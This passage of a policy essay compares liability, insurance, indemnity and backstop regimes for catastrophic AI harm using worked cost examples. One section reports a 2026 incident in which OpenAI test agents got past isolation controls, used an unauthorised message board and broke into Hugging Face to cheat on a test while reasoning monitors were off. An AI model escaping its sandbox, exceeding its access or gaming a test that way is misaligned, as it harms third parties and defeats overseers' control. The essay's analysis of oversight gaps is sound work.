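The state could also combine audits with rewards for accurate forecasts. Lehmann notes that such rewards still work when there is only a chance that someone will check the answer. For example, the state could ask each developer to predict how often each of its models would try to escape from a secure test environment, and have outside testers measure this for one model in ten. The reward for each tested model would have to be ten times as large to make up for the nine that nobody tested.

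## Which regime uses private information best and signals most clearly

Trout claims that his indemnity programme arguably makes better use of private information than the alternatives, and gives developers a clearer signal about which risks to reduce. He doesn't set the argument out formally, but it seems to need four premises:

1. The survey draws out what developers know about their risks.
2. Courts and insurers draw on less information than the survey does.
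3. The fee depends on particular disasters that the government names in advance.
4. The fee falls for a developer that reduces its risk.

Premises 1 and 2 are about information, while 3 and 4 are about the signal. The last one causes the most trouble.

### Using information and revealing it

A developer can use private information, by acting on it, without revealing it to others. Under strict liability, for example, a developer that finds a flaw in its model can fix the flaw to avoid a lawsuit and tell nobody. It could also reveal the flaw in a public report without fixing it.

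Strict liability relies on the developer to use what it knows and requires it to reveal very little until someone sues. Under an insurance mandate, inspectors learn part of what the developer knows, and the insurer uses it to set the price or conditions of cover. In Trout's survey, the developer reports what he calls the "risk implications" of its private information. It gives the probability of a disaster but keeps the underlying test results and security details secret.

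That keeps the details from attackers, but a probability is much less useful to everyone else than the details would be. If a competitor hears that experts have raised their risk estimate from 0.2% to 0.4%, it knows that something is wrong but not what to fix.

### What the survey would learn

Developers gain from a lower fee, and the Bayesian Truth Serum offers little reward for evidence that only one company has. Another problem is that Trout's sample question is about a class of models. It concerns how likely a model trained with a certain amount of compute is to cause a certain disaster within a certain time, so even an honest developer would not be reporting its own risk.

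Suppose four developers train models of the same size, and everyone puts the risk from each developer at 0.2% a year. One developer then discovers that its security is much worse than it thought and that its risk is 1%. Its expected harm rises from $2 billion to $10 billion a year. If it answers honestly, it reports the new average for the four developers, 0.4%. With 100 respondents, this raises the mean estimate by 0.002 percentage points and adds about $20 million to a fee. If the state ignores a developer's answer when calculating that developer's own fee, as Trout suggests, the other three each pay the extra $20 million and the dangerous developer pays nothing more.

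Premise 1 is therefore weak when the evidence is about one company's security or management. It is more plausible when the evidence is about a type of model, because several companies may have found that evidence separately.

### What courts and insurers would learn

Trout objects to relying on courts for Weil's punitive damages because he thinks juries would miss some of the available information. The survey would certainly draw on more people, since it could include every frontier developer and many independent experts, while a jury hears only the witnesses the two sides choose. But a court can order a developer to hand over emails and test results, so it might learn far more about that developer than the survey would reveal.

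Lawsuits can also end before outsiders learn much. After the Three Mile Island accident, the plant's owner sued the reactor's builder. Damaging information about both companies began to come out, and Trout recounts that they abruptly settled under pressure from other nuclear companies.

Premise 2 also omits that ordinary strict liability leaves the estimate to the developer. For any harm it can pay for, the developer has good reason to use everything it knows, including suspicions too vague to put in a survey, and no fee could improve on that. For a $1 trillion catastrophe, the same knowledge affects the developer's decisions only a twentieth as much as it should. If the developer in the running example learned that Precaution A would remove three-quarters of the risk instead of half, A would be worth another $500 million a year to society. The developer's saving would rise by only $25 million,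 to $75 million a year, so it still wouldn't buy A.

Strict liability also relies fully on the developer's own judgment of risk, even when that judgment is mistaken. Trout's programme would charge a developer for risks that other people believed in, even if the developer didn't. The survey can therefore bring outsiders' knowledge to bear on an overconfident developer, which liability can't do.

In his 2024 paper, he says less about private insurers but suggests that they could answer the survey too. Anything their inspectors had discovered would then affect the fee. But under a full indemnity the state bears the whole loss, so insurers have no reason to send inspectors.

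By 2025 Trout was less confident that the government could set a price. He wrote that a government agency would struggle as much as insurers to judge the risk of a particular AI company, because almost all the expertise is in the industry. He suggested solving this with a mutual that borrowed engineers from its members. Those engineers would see some of the evidence, whereas a survey would collect only their conclusions.

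### Naming the disasters

Trout expects the government to set the industry's priorities by choosing the survey questions. Suppose a developer's $2 billion fee consists of $1.2 billion for attacks on infrastructure, $600 million for engineered diseases and $200 million for loss of control over a model. The developer can see which risk adds most to its fee without waiting for an accident or guessing what a jury would decide.

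A list could also include harms that seldom lead to a successful lawsuit. Weil gives the example of AI-generated misinformation during an election. He also imagines a developer that publishes details of its training methods, which helps slower companies catch up and makes the leaders less cautious. In that case, the chain of causes is too long for a court to hold the first developer liable. An agency could charge for such harms without proving who caused them, but careful developers would pay too.

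Premise 3 is therefore mostly true, but the bill identifies the disasters a developer is charged for without specifying which precautions to take. A developer that owes $1.2 billion for attacks on infrastructure still has to decide whether to restrict access to its model, retrain it or delay its release. An insurer that refuses cover until the model passes a specific test gives much more practical instructions, but they address a much smaller part of the problem.

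The survey's list of disasters will also be incomplete. Under strict liability, a developer pays for a disaster that nobody imagined, up to the limit of its assets. Under Trout's programme, that disaster adds nothing to the fee until someone adds it to the survey. His review of insurance found that neither markets nor governments had foreseen the September 2001 attacks or the long pandemic lockdowns. The government could add new disasters each year, but the first developer to notice one would have no financial reason to mention it.

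### One fee scale for everyone

Trout's fee depends on effective compute, so developers training at the same level would pay the same. He refers to a developer's "individualized" fee only when he suggests leaving out that developer's own answer. Fees would then differ slightly depending on whose answers counted, but not on how safe each developer was.

An industry-wide fee can still fall when one developer becomes safer, provided the respondents hear about it. Suppose there are four identical developers and one spends $300 million on A, which cuts its risk from 0.2% to 0.1%. The average risk falls to 0.175%, so each developer's fee falls by $250 million. Together they save $1 billion, which equals the expected harm avoided, but the developer that bought A saves less than it spent. If all four bought A, each would come out $700 million ahead, but each would do better still by leaving A to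 the others.

The result depends on the number of developers. With three, the buyer would save $333 million and A would be only just worth the money. With ten, the buyer would save only $100 million.

An industry-wide fee is better than an individual fee at getting developers to reveal cheap safety techniques, though an individual fee is better at getting them to adopt expensive ones. Suppose a developer could spend $300 million on a new technique that would halve everyone's risk and that the others could copy for almost nothing. Under an industry-wide fee, the developer's own fee would fall by $1 billion once they had all adopted the technique, so it would gain by doing the research and publishing it. Under an individual fee, it would save the same $1 billion by using the technique itself and would gain nothing from telling its competitors. It might even keep the technique secret so that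 they had to go on paying more.

The American nuclear industry offers some evidence that making companies share accident costs doesn't make them police each other. Congress required reactor owners to share these costs in 1975, but Trout points out that they formed no effective body to supervise one another until after Three Mile Island, four years later. However, those contributions were due only after an accident, and AI developers might pay more attention to an annual fee.

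### What an individual fee would require

With an individual fee, the developer that bought A would keep the whole $1 billion saving. But the state would have to know whether the developer had adopted A, whether A was working and whether the rest of its security had worsened. Trout hopes the survey will make such investigation largely unnecessary, so an individual fee would lose some of the savings, secrecy and friendlier relations with the government that he expects from the survey.

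The state could reduce the problem by asking experts about precautions as well as compute. They would estimate the risk from a model of a given size with and without a particular precaution, and inspectors would then only have to check whether each developer used it. This works only for precautions that experts already know about, so a developer would get no discount for a technique it had just invented.

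Another approach is to start every developer on a high fee and offer discounts to those that can prove they are safer. Safe developers would probably come forward, but they would report only good news. If a developer discovered that the safety measure behind its discount of $1 billion a year had stopped working, telling the state would cost it that discount.

### What Precaution A saves under each regime

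The table uses the figures from the running example, in which A costs $300 million a year and halves the chance of the catastrophe. Each regime also needs assumptions of its own:

- Under strict liability, every victim wins without legal costs.
- Near misses happen in 10% of years, and courts estimate the risk correctly and award $19 billion in punitive damages each time.
- The $2 billion insurance policy costs $200 million a year, and the insurer halves the premium when the developer buys A.
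- The indemnity covers the whole loss, so the developer keeps its $50 billion after a catastrophe.
- The industry-wide fee applies to four identical developers, and the survey's respondents know what A has achieved.
- The state can measure each developer's risk when it sets an individual fee.

The last column shows how much A would save if the most doubtful of these assumptions failed.

| Regime | Yearly saving from A | Developer's net gain | Saving in a less favourable case |
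|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $50 million | –$250 million | $25 million if the developer has an even chance of a government rescue |
| Punitive damages after near misses | $1 billion | $700 million | $50 million to $95 million if courts limit the award to nine times compensation |
| $2 billion insurance mandate | $150 million | –$150 million | $52 million if the discount only matches the fall in expected claims |
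| Indemnity with a flat fee | $0 | –$300 million | $0 |
| Indemnity with an industry-wide fee | $250 million | –$50 million | $0 if respondents don't know about A |
| Indemnity with an individual fee | $1 billion | $700 million | $0 if the state doesn't know about A |

(The range for punitive damages depends on whether A also makes near misses less common.)

On these figures, Trout's claim about signals holds for an individual fee but not for the compute-based fee he describes. An individual fee gives a stronger signal than strict liability or the insurance mandate, as long as the respondents learn of A. If A is secret, the developer saves nothing and would have had more reason to buy it under strict liability.

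Punitive damages and the individual fee both reward A in full, and both need someone outside the company to estimate the risk. A jury does this for punitive damages after a near miss, while the state does it for the individual fee and doesn't have to wait for a near miss. The state's estimate doesn't have to be very accurate either, because the developer breaks even if the state recognises only 30% of the improvement.

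### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks and meant to keep them cut off from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents running on the models got past those controls and broke into Hugging Face and parts of OpenAI's own research systems, mainly to cheat on the test. Most of the activity came from an experimental model that OpenAI never intended to release.

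The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's main servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Legal IT Insider's *The five-day gap* adds that Hugging Face found unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with its public models. Anthropic and Meta later disclosed break-ins by their own models, and Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) says that none of the three companies' incidents caused any reported damage. Hugging Face still had to investigate and secure its systems. The examples below assume that this work cost $10 million, an illustrative figure.

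OpenAI had missed several warnings. In late May, one of its teams noticed an agent using an unauthorised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm about related activity, but the staff on call let the test continue. OpenAI says that the leaders who dealt with another security problem in early July did not know how significant the message board was. The company also had software that could monitor the models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it wasn't running it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

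Afterwards, OpenAI shut down the experimental model, paused some training and required monitoring in tests where its most capable models use tools. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when the company published its account on 26 August. By then, Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company. In late September, a public-interest law group sued OpenAI over the break-in (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The suit asks a court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again, and OpenAI calls it meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

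### What OpenAI would have paid

Under strict liability, OpenAI would have paid nothing before the break-in and about $10 million after it. Hugging Face could easily have proved causation, because OpenAI has confirmed that its models were responsible. A negligence claim might have succeeded too, given the missed warnings and the unused monitoring software. Laws that require intent are hard to apply here. Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* notes that the main federal hacking statute is one of them, and that nobody at OpenAI intended to attack Hugging Face.

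OpenAI can easily afford $10 million, so strict liability should have given it the right incentive to prevent this particular harm. If monitoring the tests had cost $1 million and removed a one-in-five chance of the break-in, it would have been worth the money. But although one team had seen the behaviour, the leaders who could have ordered the monitoring didn't understand the danger. All the regimes miss this kind of gap because they treat a developer as one person who either knows something or doesn't. A larger potential bill might have made the leaders look harder for bad news, but it would not have helped them know where to look.

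Weil's punitive damages might have made the bill much larger. With a cap of nine times compensation, OpenAI would have paid up to $90 million more. Without a cap, it would have paid $19 billion, using the figures from the running example. The jury would have had to decide whether these agents could have done something far worse. Hugging Face's lawyers would surely have quoted OpenAI's description of the incident as a "warning shot". OpenAI's first statement on the incident described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test (OpenAI, 2026), so its lawyers could have argued that the models were not pursuing any larger goal. Hugging Face could have replied that the models attacked a real company for the sake of a test score.

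The threat of a $19 billion award would also have given OpenAI a reason to say less. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, no one had traced it to OpenAI. OpenAI itself made the connection four days later. A developer facing such an award might investigate less eagerly and would be more reluctant to publish the phrase "warning shot".

Under the $2 billion insurance mandate, OpenAI would have been paying $200 million a year before the break-in, at the rate used in the table. The policy probably wouldn't have covered Hugging Face's costs, because the mandate is for catastrophes, but the insurer could have raised the premium at the next renewal. Inspectors visiting in June might have spoken to the team that had noticed the agents' behaviour, or discovered that nobody was monitoring the tests. The insurer could then have made monitoring a condition of cover. Among the other regimes,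 only an individual fee backed by similar inspections could have given OpenAI such a specific instruction before the break-in.

An insurer could have suspected a problem without inside information. According to Insurance Business' *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage*, a May 2026 report by METR, an independent research group, had already documented 44 incidents of misbehaviour by agents from all the major developers. It is less clear that an insurer would have responded with a rule about monitoring internal tests. Claims Journal describes insurers reviewing their cyber policies in late August, after the break-in.

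A flat-fee indemnity would have cost OpenAI the same before and after. If it had covered smaller harms, the state would have paid Hugging Face, and OpenAI would have had no financial reason to change anything.

An industry-wide fee would at least have applied to the experimental model if its training used enough compute, since Trout would charge for training whether or not the developer released the model. But before July, the fee could have reflected OpenAI's warnings only if the survey respondent knew about them. If staff at several companies had already seen similar behaviour, their combined answers might have revealed a wider problem before anyone published details.

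After the break-in, the fee would have stayed fixed until the next survey. If experts had then raised their average estimate from 0.2% to 0.3%, each of four developers would have paid another $1 billion a year, including any that had already been monitoring its tests. OpenAI would have paid a quarter of the total increase, and if its repairs later reduced its own risk, it would have received only a quarter of the saving. Some of the extra charge to the others might have been fair, given what Anthropic and Meta disclosed. But no developer could have learned from its bill that it should monitor internal tests.

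An individual fee could have rewarded OpenAI's repairs directly. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to attack computer infrastructure in this kind of test can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. Suppose $100 million of OpenAI's annual fee reflected the danger from such tests. If the state's own testers confirmed the result, and the danger of a catastrophe fell in proportion, the repair would save OpenAI about $99 million a year. The proportional fall is a big assumption, because a model's behaviour in one test may be a poor guide to rare disasters. OpenAI had also deliberately removed some safeguards to find out what the models could do, so a discount for keeping safeguards on might lead developers to learn less about their own models.

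Before July, the individual fee would have been too low unless inspectors had discovered what OpenAI's leaders had missed, and they would have needed broad access to do that. Two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, published an analysis of the incident at OpenAI's request. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, which excludes the warnings in May and June. Inspectors setting a fee would need the right to choose which dates to examine.

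## Combining the regimes in layers

A government could use one remedy for smaller losses and another for larger ones, much as a company buys several insurance policies that pay out one after another. Trout's two 2024 papers can be combined this way. In the paper on insurable catastrophes, he proposes that developers be strictly and exclusively liable up to a cap and be required to hold insurance. For larger catastrophes, he proposes the indemnity with risk-based fees.

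Weil's combination of strict liability, compulsory insurance and punitive damages is also layered. Under his proposal a developer pays for the largest risks after a near miss, while under Trout's it pays the state in advance. Using both in full would charge the developer twice for the same risk. In the running example, the developer would pay a $2 billion fee each year and expect to pay another $1.9 billion in punitive damages.

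### How the layers affect each other

Suppose four identical developers each have $50 billion in assets, and one causes a $1 trillion catastrophe. The table shows one way to divide the loss, and how much each payer would save in a typical year if that developer bought Precaution A.

| Part of the loss | Who pays | Expected yearly saving from A |
|---|---|---|
| First $2 billion | The insurer | $2 million |
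| Next $50 billion | The developer that caused it | $50 million |
| Next $150 billion | The other three developers | $150 million |
| Last $798 billion | The state | $798 million |

The savings total $1 billion, however the law divides the loss. But A costs $300 million, and the developer directly saves only $50 million. To break even, it would need another $250 million through a lower premium, a lower fee or payments from its rivals. Extra layers get more money to victims, but they make the developer more careful only if the other payers reward it for reducing their risk.

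An upper layer can make a lower one possible. Trout and colleagues credit the Price-Anderson Act with giving private insurers the confidence to enter the market. But an insurer that can lose only $2 billion has no financial incentive to limit damage beyond that amount. The shutdown system that limited the damage to $200 billion would save the state nearly $1.6 billion a year and the insurer nothing, so the state would have to ask for it.

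The state could also help the insurer price its policy. Trout and colleagues suggest giving insurers summary scores from classified tests, such as tests of whether a model can help make biological weapons. No private evaluator could produce these scores. Even with them, the insurer would save only $2 million a year if the developer bought A.

Weil's layers can conflict. Trout and colleagues, who include Weil, note that limiting or banning punitive damages would make liability easier to insure, whereas Weil wants to expand them. Suppose near misses happen in 10% of years and each leads to a $19 billion award. An insurer whose $2 billion policy covered punitive damages would expect to pay about $200 million a year for near misses alone, which is the whole premium. Excluding punitive damages would make the policy easier to sell but give the insurer less reason to prevent near misses.

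### When a cap reduces care

Bankruptcy already limits what a developer can lose. Trout argues that a legal cap well above the developer's assets, backed by compulsory insurance, would therefore put more money at stake than now. He suggests a limit of about $200 billion because he thinks safety spending on rare disasters is "likely inelastic", meaning it responds only weakly to higher liability. He expects a higher cap mainly to reduce developers' activity.

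Dividing a precaution's annual cost by how much it reduces the annual chance of a catastrophe gives the sum a developer must have at stake before the precaution pays for itself. If a catastrophe would do $1 trillion of harm, a $200 billion cap discourages every precaution for which that sum is between $200 billion and $1 trillion. For A, the sum is $300 billion, so the developer would refuse it. If A cost $150 million a year, the sum would be $150 billion and the cap would not discourage it. Trout is right if few precautions fall between the cap and the full harm.

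Even if spending is inelastic, the amount of harm may not be. Suppose that instead of A, the developer could buy a series of precautions, each of which costs $80 million a year and halves the remaining risk. With $200 billion at stake, it would buy two, reducing the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 0.2% to 0.05%. With $1 trillion at stake, it would buy four, reducing the chance to 0.0125%. Spending only doubles when liability is five times higher, from $160 million to $320 million a year, but the extra $160 million prevents $375 million of expected harm a year.

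Trout treats lower activity as a disadvantage of a high cap because frontier AI may benefit many people who don't pay for it. But some activity isn't worth having, such as the line of work that earns the developer $500 million a year and causes $2 billion of expected harm. Full insurance up to a $200 billion cap would cost $400 million at a fair price, so the developer would continue the work and keep $100 million.

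He also argues that premiums would be unaffordable without a cap. This is true if the law requires insurance for everything the developer might owe. If it requires only a $2 billion policy, the policy limit already protects the insurer, and a $200 billion cap adds no further protection. The cap wouldn't affect the developer's care either, because victims could collect at most $52 billion from the developer and its insurer. The cap would matter only if the developer became richer or bought much more insurance.

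The indemnity could remove the problem if the state charged the developer for the expected harm above $200 billion. A would then reduce that charge by $800 million a year, so the developer would buy A. The cap is therefore much easier to defend as part of Trout's full design than on its own.

Under exclusive liability, the other part of Trout's design, victims can sue only the developer. Trout and colleagues explain that this usually doesn't stop the developer from trying to recover money from a careless customer, for example through a contract.

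The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for American states, would make developers strictly liable for catastrophes, such as those that kill at least 100 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. It would also stop them from passing the cost on by contract. The Act would not make independent customers or cloud providers liable, although victims could still sue them under other laws.

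The bill doesn't cap liability or require insurance. If several developers helped build a model, victims could collect the full damages from any of them. That helps when one developer builds on another's model, but a developer that trained its model alone would still have only $50 billion to lose. The bill also wouldn't cover smaller near misses, so it would have to work alongside other liability rules.

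### Making rivals share the bill

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that when a developer can't fully pay for a catastrophe, the other frontier developers should pay the rest. He models this on the state funds through which insurance companies must cover a failed insurer's claims. Each developer's share would depend on a formula for its riskiness, which might include its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. Friedman expects developers to watch each other more closely if they have to pay for each other's disasters.

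In most versions, the others would pay only after the responsible developer had used up its own money. That developer would still lose its $50 billion, so it would have no less reason to be careful. Friedman also considers making the others pay sooner to prevent a bankruptcy, because the developer might be close to an important safety discovery or might fall into worse hands. If the others paid for everything above $20 billion, A would save the responsible developer only $20 million a year, which would weaken its incentive to be careful. He suggests restoring some of that incentive by making the developer repay the others over time.

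Shared liability would not give the four developers enough reason to buy A. If one of them bought it, the four together would save $200 million a year, which is less than A costs. They would break even only if there were six of them. Shared liability works much better for safety research that everyone can copy. Suppose one developer could spend $300 million a year on a technique that halved all four developers' risks. Under ordinary strict liability, the technique would save each developer $50 million a year, or $200 million in total. Under shared liability, it would save each $200 million, or $800 million in total. The developers would therefore have good reason to fund it together, as Friedman hopes.

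His formula is less convincing. Buying A would not change a developer's computing power, model size or revenue, so the developer's share would stay the same. And in a $1 trillion catastrophe, the formula would hardly matter, because all four developers would lose everything they owned.

#### Could rivals see enough?

Friedman argues that developers understand the technology better than regulators and can respond to problems faster. A rival may know what to look for, but it also needs access. OpenAI's own leaders missed the warnings before the Hugging Face break-in, so a competitor would have had little chance of catching them. Developers could agree to independent audits, and Friedman would add an antitrust exemption so that they could cooperate. They would still have to trust the auditors with their secrets, and some developers might exaggerate a competitor's problems to slow it down.

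Each rival would also prefer to leave the monitoring to the others. In the example, three rivals would save $50 million each if the fourth developer bought A. An inspection that persuaded it to do so would be worth $150 million to the three of them, but if the inspection cost $60 million, none of them would pay for it alone. A mutual insurer could spread the cost among its members. Friedman suggests that it offer basic cover to developers that meet minimum standards and more cover to those that take further precautions.

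#### Could the industry pay?

Whether the four developers could pay for a disaster depends on its size. Friedman cites estimates of $125 billion for the damage from Hurricane Katrina and, like Trout, $16 trillion for the coronavirus pandemic. With $200 billion between them, the developers could cover the damage from Katrina but only about 1% of the damage from the pandemic. Some real AI companies are much richer, but a catastrophe caused by one of them would probably make investors less willing to fund the others.

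A legislature might also hesitate to bankrupt three developers for something the fourth did. If it capped each rival's share at $5 billion, a limit like the one on American reactor owners but much larger, the rivals would contribute only $15 billion in total. Each would then save just $5 million a year if the fourth developer bought A, so each would have less reason to watch that developer.

### Catastrophe bonds

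Investors could provide some of the money. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that developers issue catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a separate legal entity, which keeps it in safe assets. The developer pays them a high return each year. If a catastrophe meets the conditions in the contract, the money goes towards the damage and the investors lose it.

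The return has to cover the expected loss and reward investors for taking the risk. AI Frontiers assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would want four to six times that on top, so developers would pay 10% to 14% a year. If five developers each spent $10 million a year, they could support bonds worth about $350 million to $500 million. AI Frontiers suggests the market might grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

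That is still less than 1% of a $1 trillion loss. The effect on care would be small too. With a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe, the same formula puts the yearly cost of a $500 million bond at $5 million to $7 million. If A halved the risk, the developer would save at most $3.5 million a year.

AI Frontiers would increase the incentive by charging riskier developers more, based on an independent index of their safety practices. Building the index is the hard part, but if it worked, insurers could use it to set premiums, and the state could use it to set the individual fees that Trout's indemnity needs. Trout and colleagues doubt that bond prices could replace such an index, because investors know much less than developers about the risk. They also note that catastrophe bonds are expensive, because investors must put up all the money in advance, and provide only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber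 market.

Every bond needs a trigger, the event that makes investors pay. The trigger could be a court's award of damages, which links payment to actual liability but may leave victims waiting for years. It could instead be an event that someone can measure quickly, such as an AI system taking control of more than a certain amount of computing power. That trigger might have made investors pay after the break-in at Hugging Face, which caused no reported damage. It might also miss a pandemic that began when a model helped someone make a virus.

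A trigger could instead depend on the industry's total losses. Payment could then begin without proof of which developer was responsible, but each developer would have less reason to prevent its own accidents. AI Frontiers suggests a compromise in which money is set aside when a measured event occurs, and a court later decides whether to release it.

AI Frontiers argues that if nobody bought the bonds at plausible prices, this would suggest the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. But investors could also refuse because an AI disaster would probably hurt technology shares, so the bonds would lose money just when many investors could least afford it.

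### Plans for a federal backstop

Several proposals would add government coverage above these private layers. *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* proposes a scheme like Price-Anderson, with its own pricing model and oversight. Its examples include health care and self-driving vehicles. Harms in those fields should be easier to price than a trillion-dollar catastrophe because they happen more often, but for the same reason, insuring them may not require government money for long.

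*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls on Congress to prepare a backstop in stages. Companies would bear the first losses, the industry would share the next ones, and the government would pay only after that. CSIS wants better data on AI incidents first because Congress can't sensibly design a backstop without it. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI systems, sponsored the research.

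CSIS suggests about $500 million for the first layer and tens of billions for the second, and credits these figures to Trout and colleagues. But their report gives $500 million and about $13 billion as the layers of the nuclear scheme, and calls the proportions in its AI diagram illustrative. Both works also describe the government as the third layer in Price-Anderson, but for large reactors the Act now commits Congress only to deciding what to do if the industry's money runs out. An AI law that copied it would leave victims with the same uncertainty.

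A backstop could make developers less careful even if it never paid out. CSIS says it would then cost nothing, which might be true for taxpayers. Suppose the developer in the running example paid the first $500 million of any loss, the four developers shared the next $20 billion equally, and the government paid the rest without charging a fee. The developer would have $5.5 billion at stake instead of $50 billion, and A would save it $5.5 million a year.

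Government cover would also need a clear trigger. After the NotPetya cyberattack in 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers argued over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to a claim of about $1.4 billion. They settled in January 2024, the day before New Jersey's highest court was due to hear the case. To avoid similar disputes, CSIS wants the law to specify in advance which kinds of AI failure count, how large the losses must be and which official decides.

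Not everyone thinks a backstop is necessary. CSIS cites the insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, who expect a private market to develop as it did for cyberattacks. Existing policies have already paid some AI claims. This is a good reason not to give government money to ordinary AI businesses, but little reason to think a backstop is unnecessary for a loss larger than insurers could survive.

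### What governments have done in 2026

This year's state laws deal with information rather than compensation for catastrophes. According to CSIS, Illinois now requires frontier developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. Connecticut has authorised a pilot, starting in July 2027, in which private bodies will verify AI systems and courts will be able to consider the results as evidence. Neither measure creates a government indemnity.

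Congress had not passed a federal AI law by mid-October, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Anthropic's draft would let the government ask a judge to block a model that posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. In November it was still an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

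Other proposals would strengthen liability or regulation. Senators have discussed requiring developers to show that they take reasonable care, though Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) gives the plan little chance of becoming law. On 7 October, a House Democrat released a draft that would make it easier to sue developers, Grande (2026) reports in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. None of these reports describes a federal indemnity or backstop.

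A bill in Illinois, SB 3444, would instead limit when people can sue developers over catastrophes. OpenAI supported it in April, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). To qualify for this protection, a developer would have to publish safety reports and show that it had not acted intentionally or recklessly. If the developer in the running example met those conditions and no longer had to pay for a catastrophe, A would save it nothing. Unlike Trout's cap, the protection Tech Newsday describes includes neither compulsory insurance nor a fee to replace the lost incentive.

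China has gone further towards public support for AI insurance. CSIS reports that guidelines from March 2026 call for a national reserve to support insurance in priority technology sectors, with trials in three regions. But the aim is to help companies adopt new technology faster, and CSIS does not describe a fee that falls when a developer reduces its risk of catastrophe.
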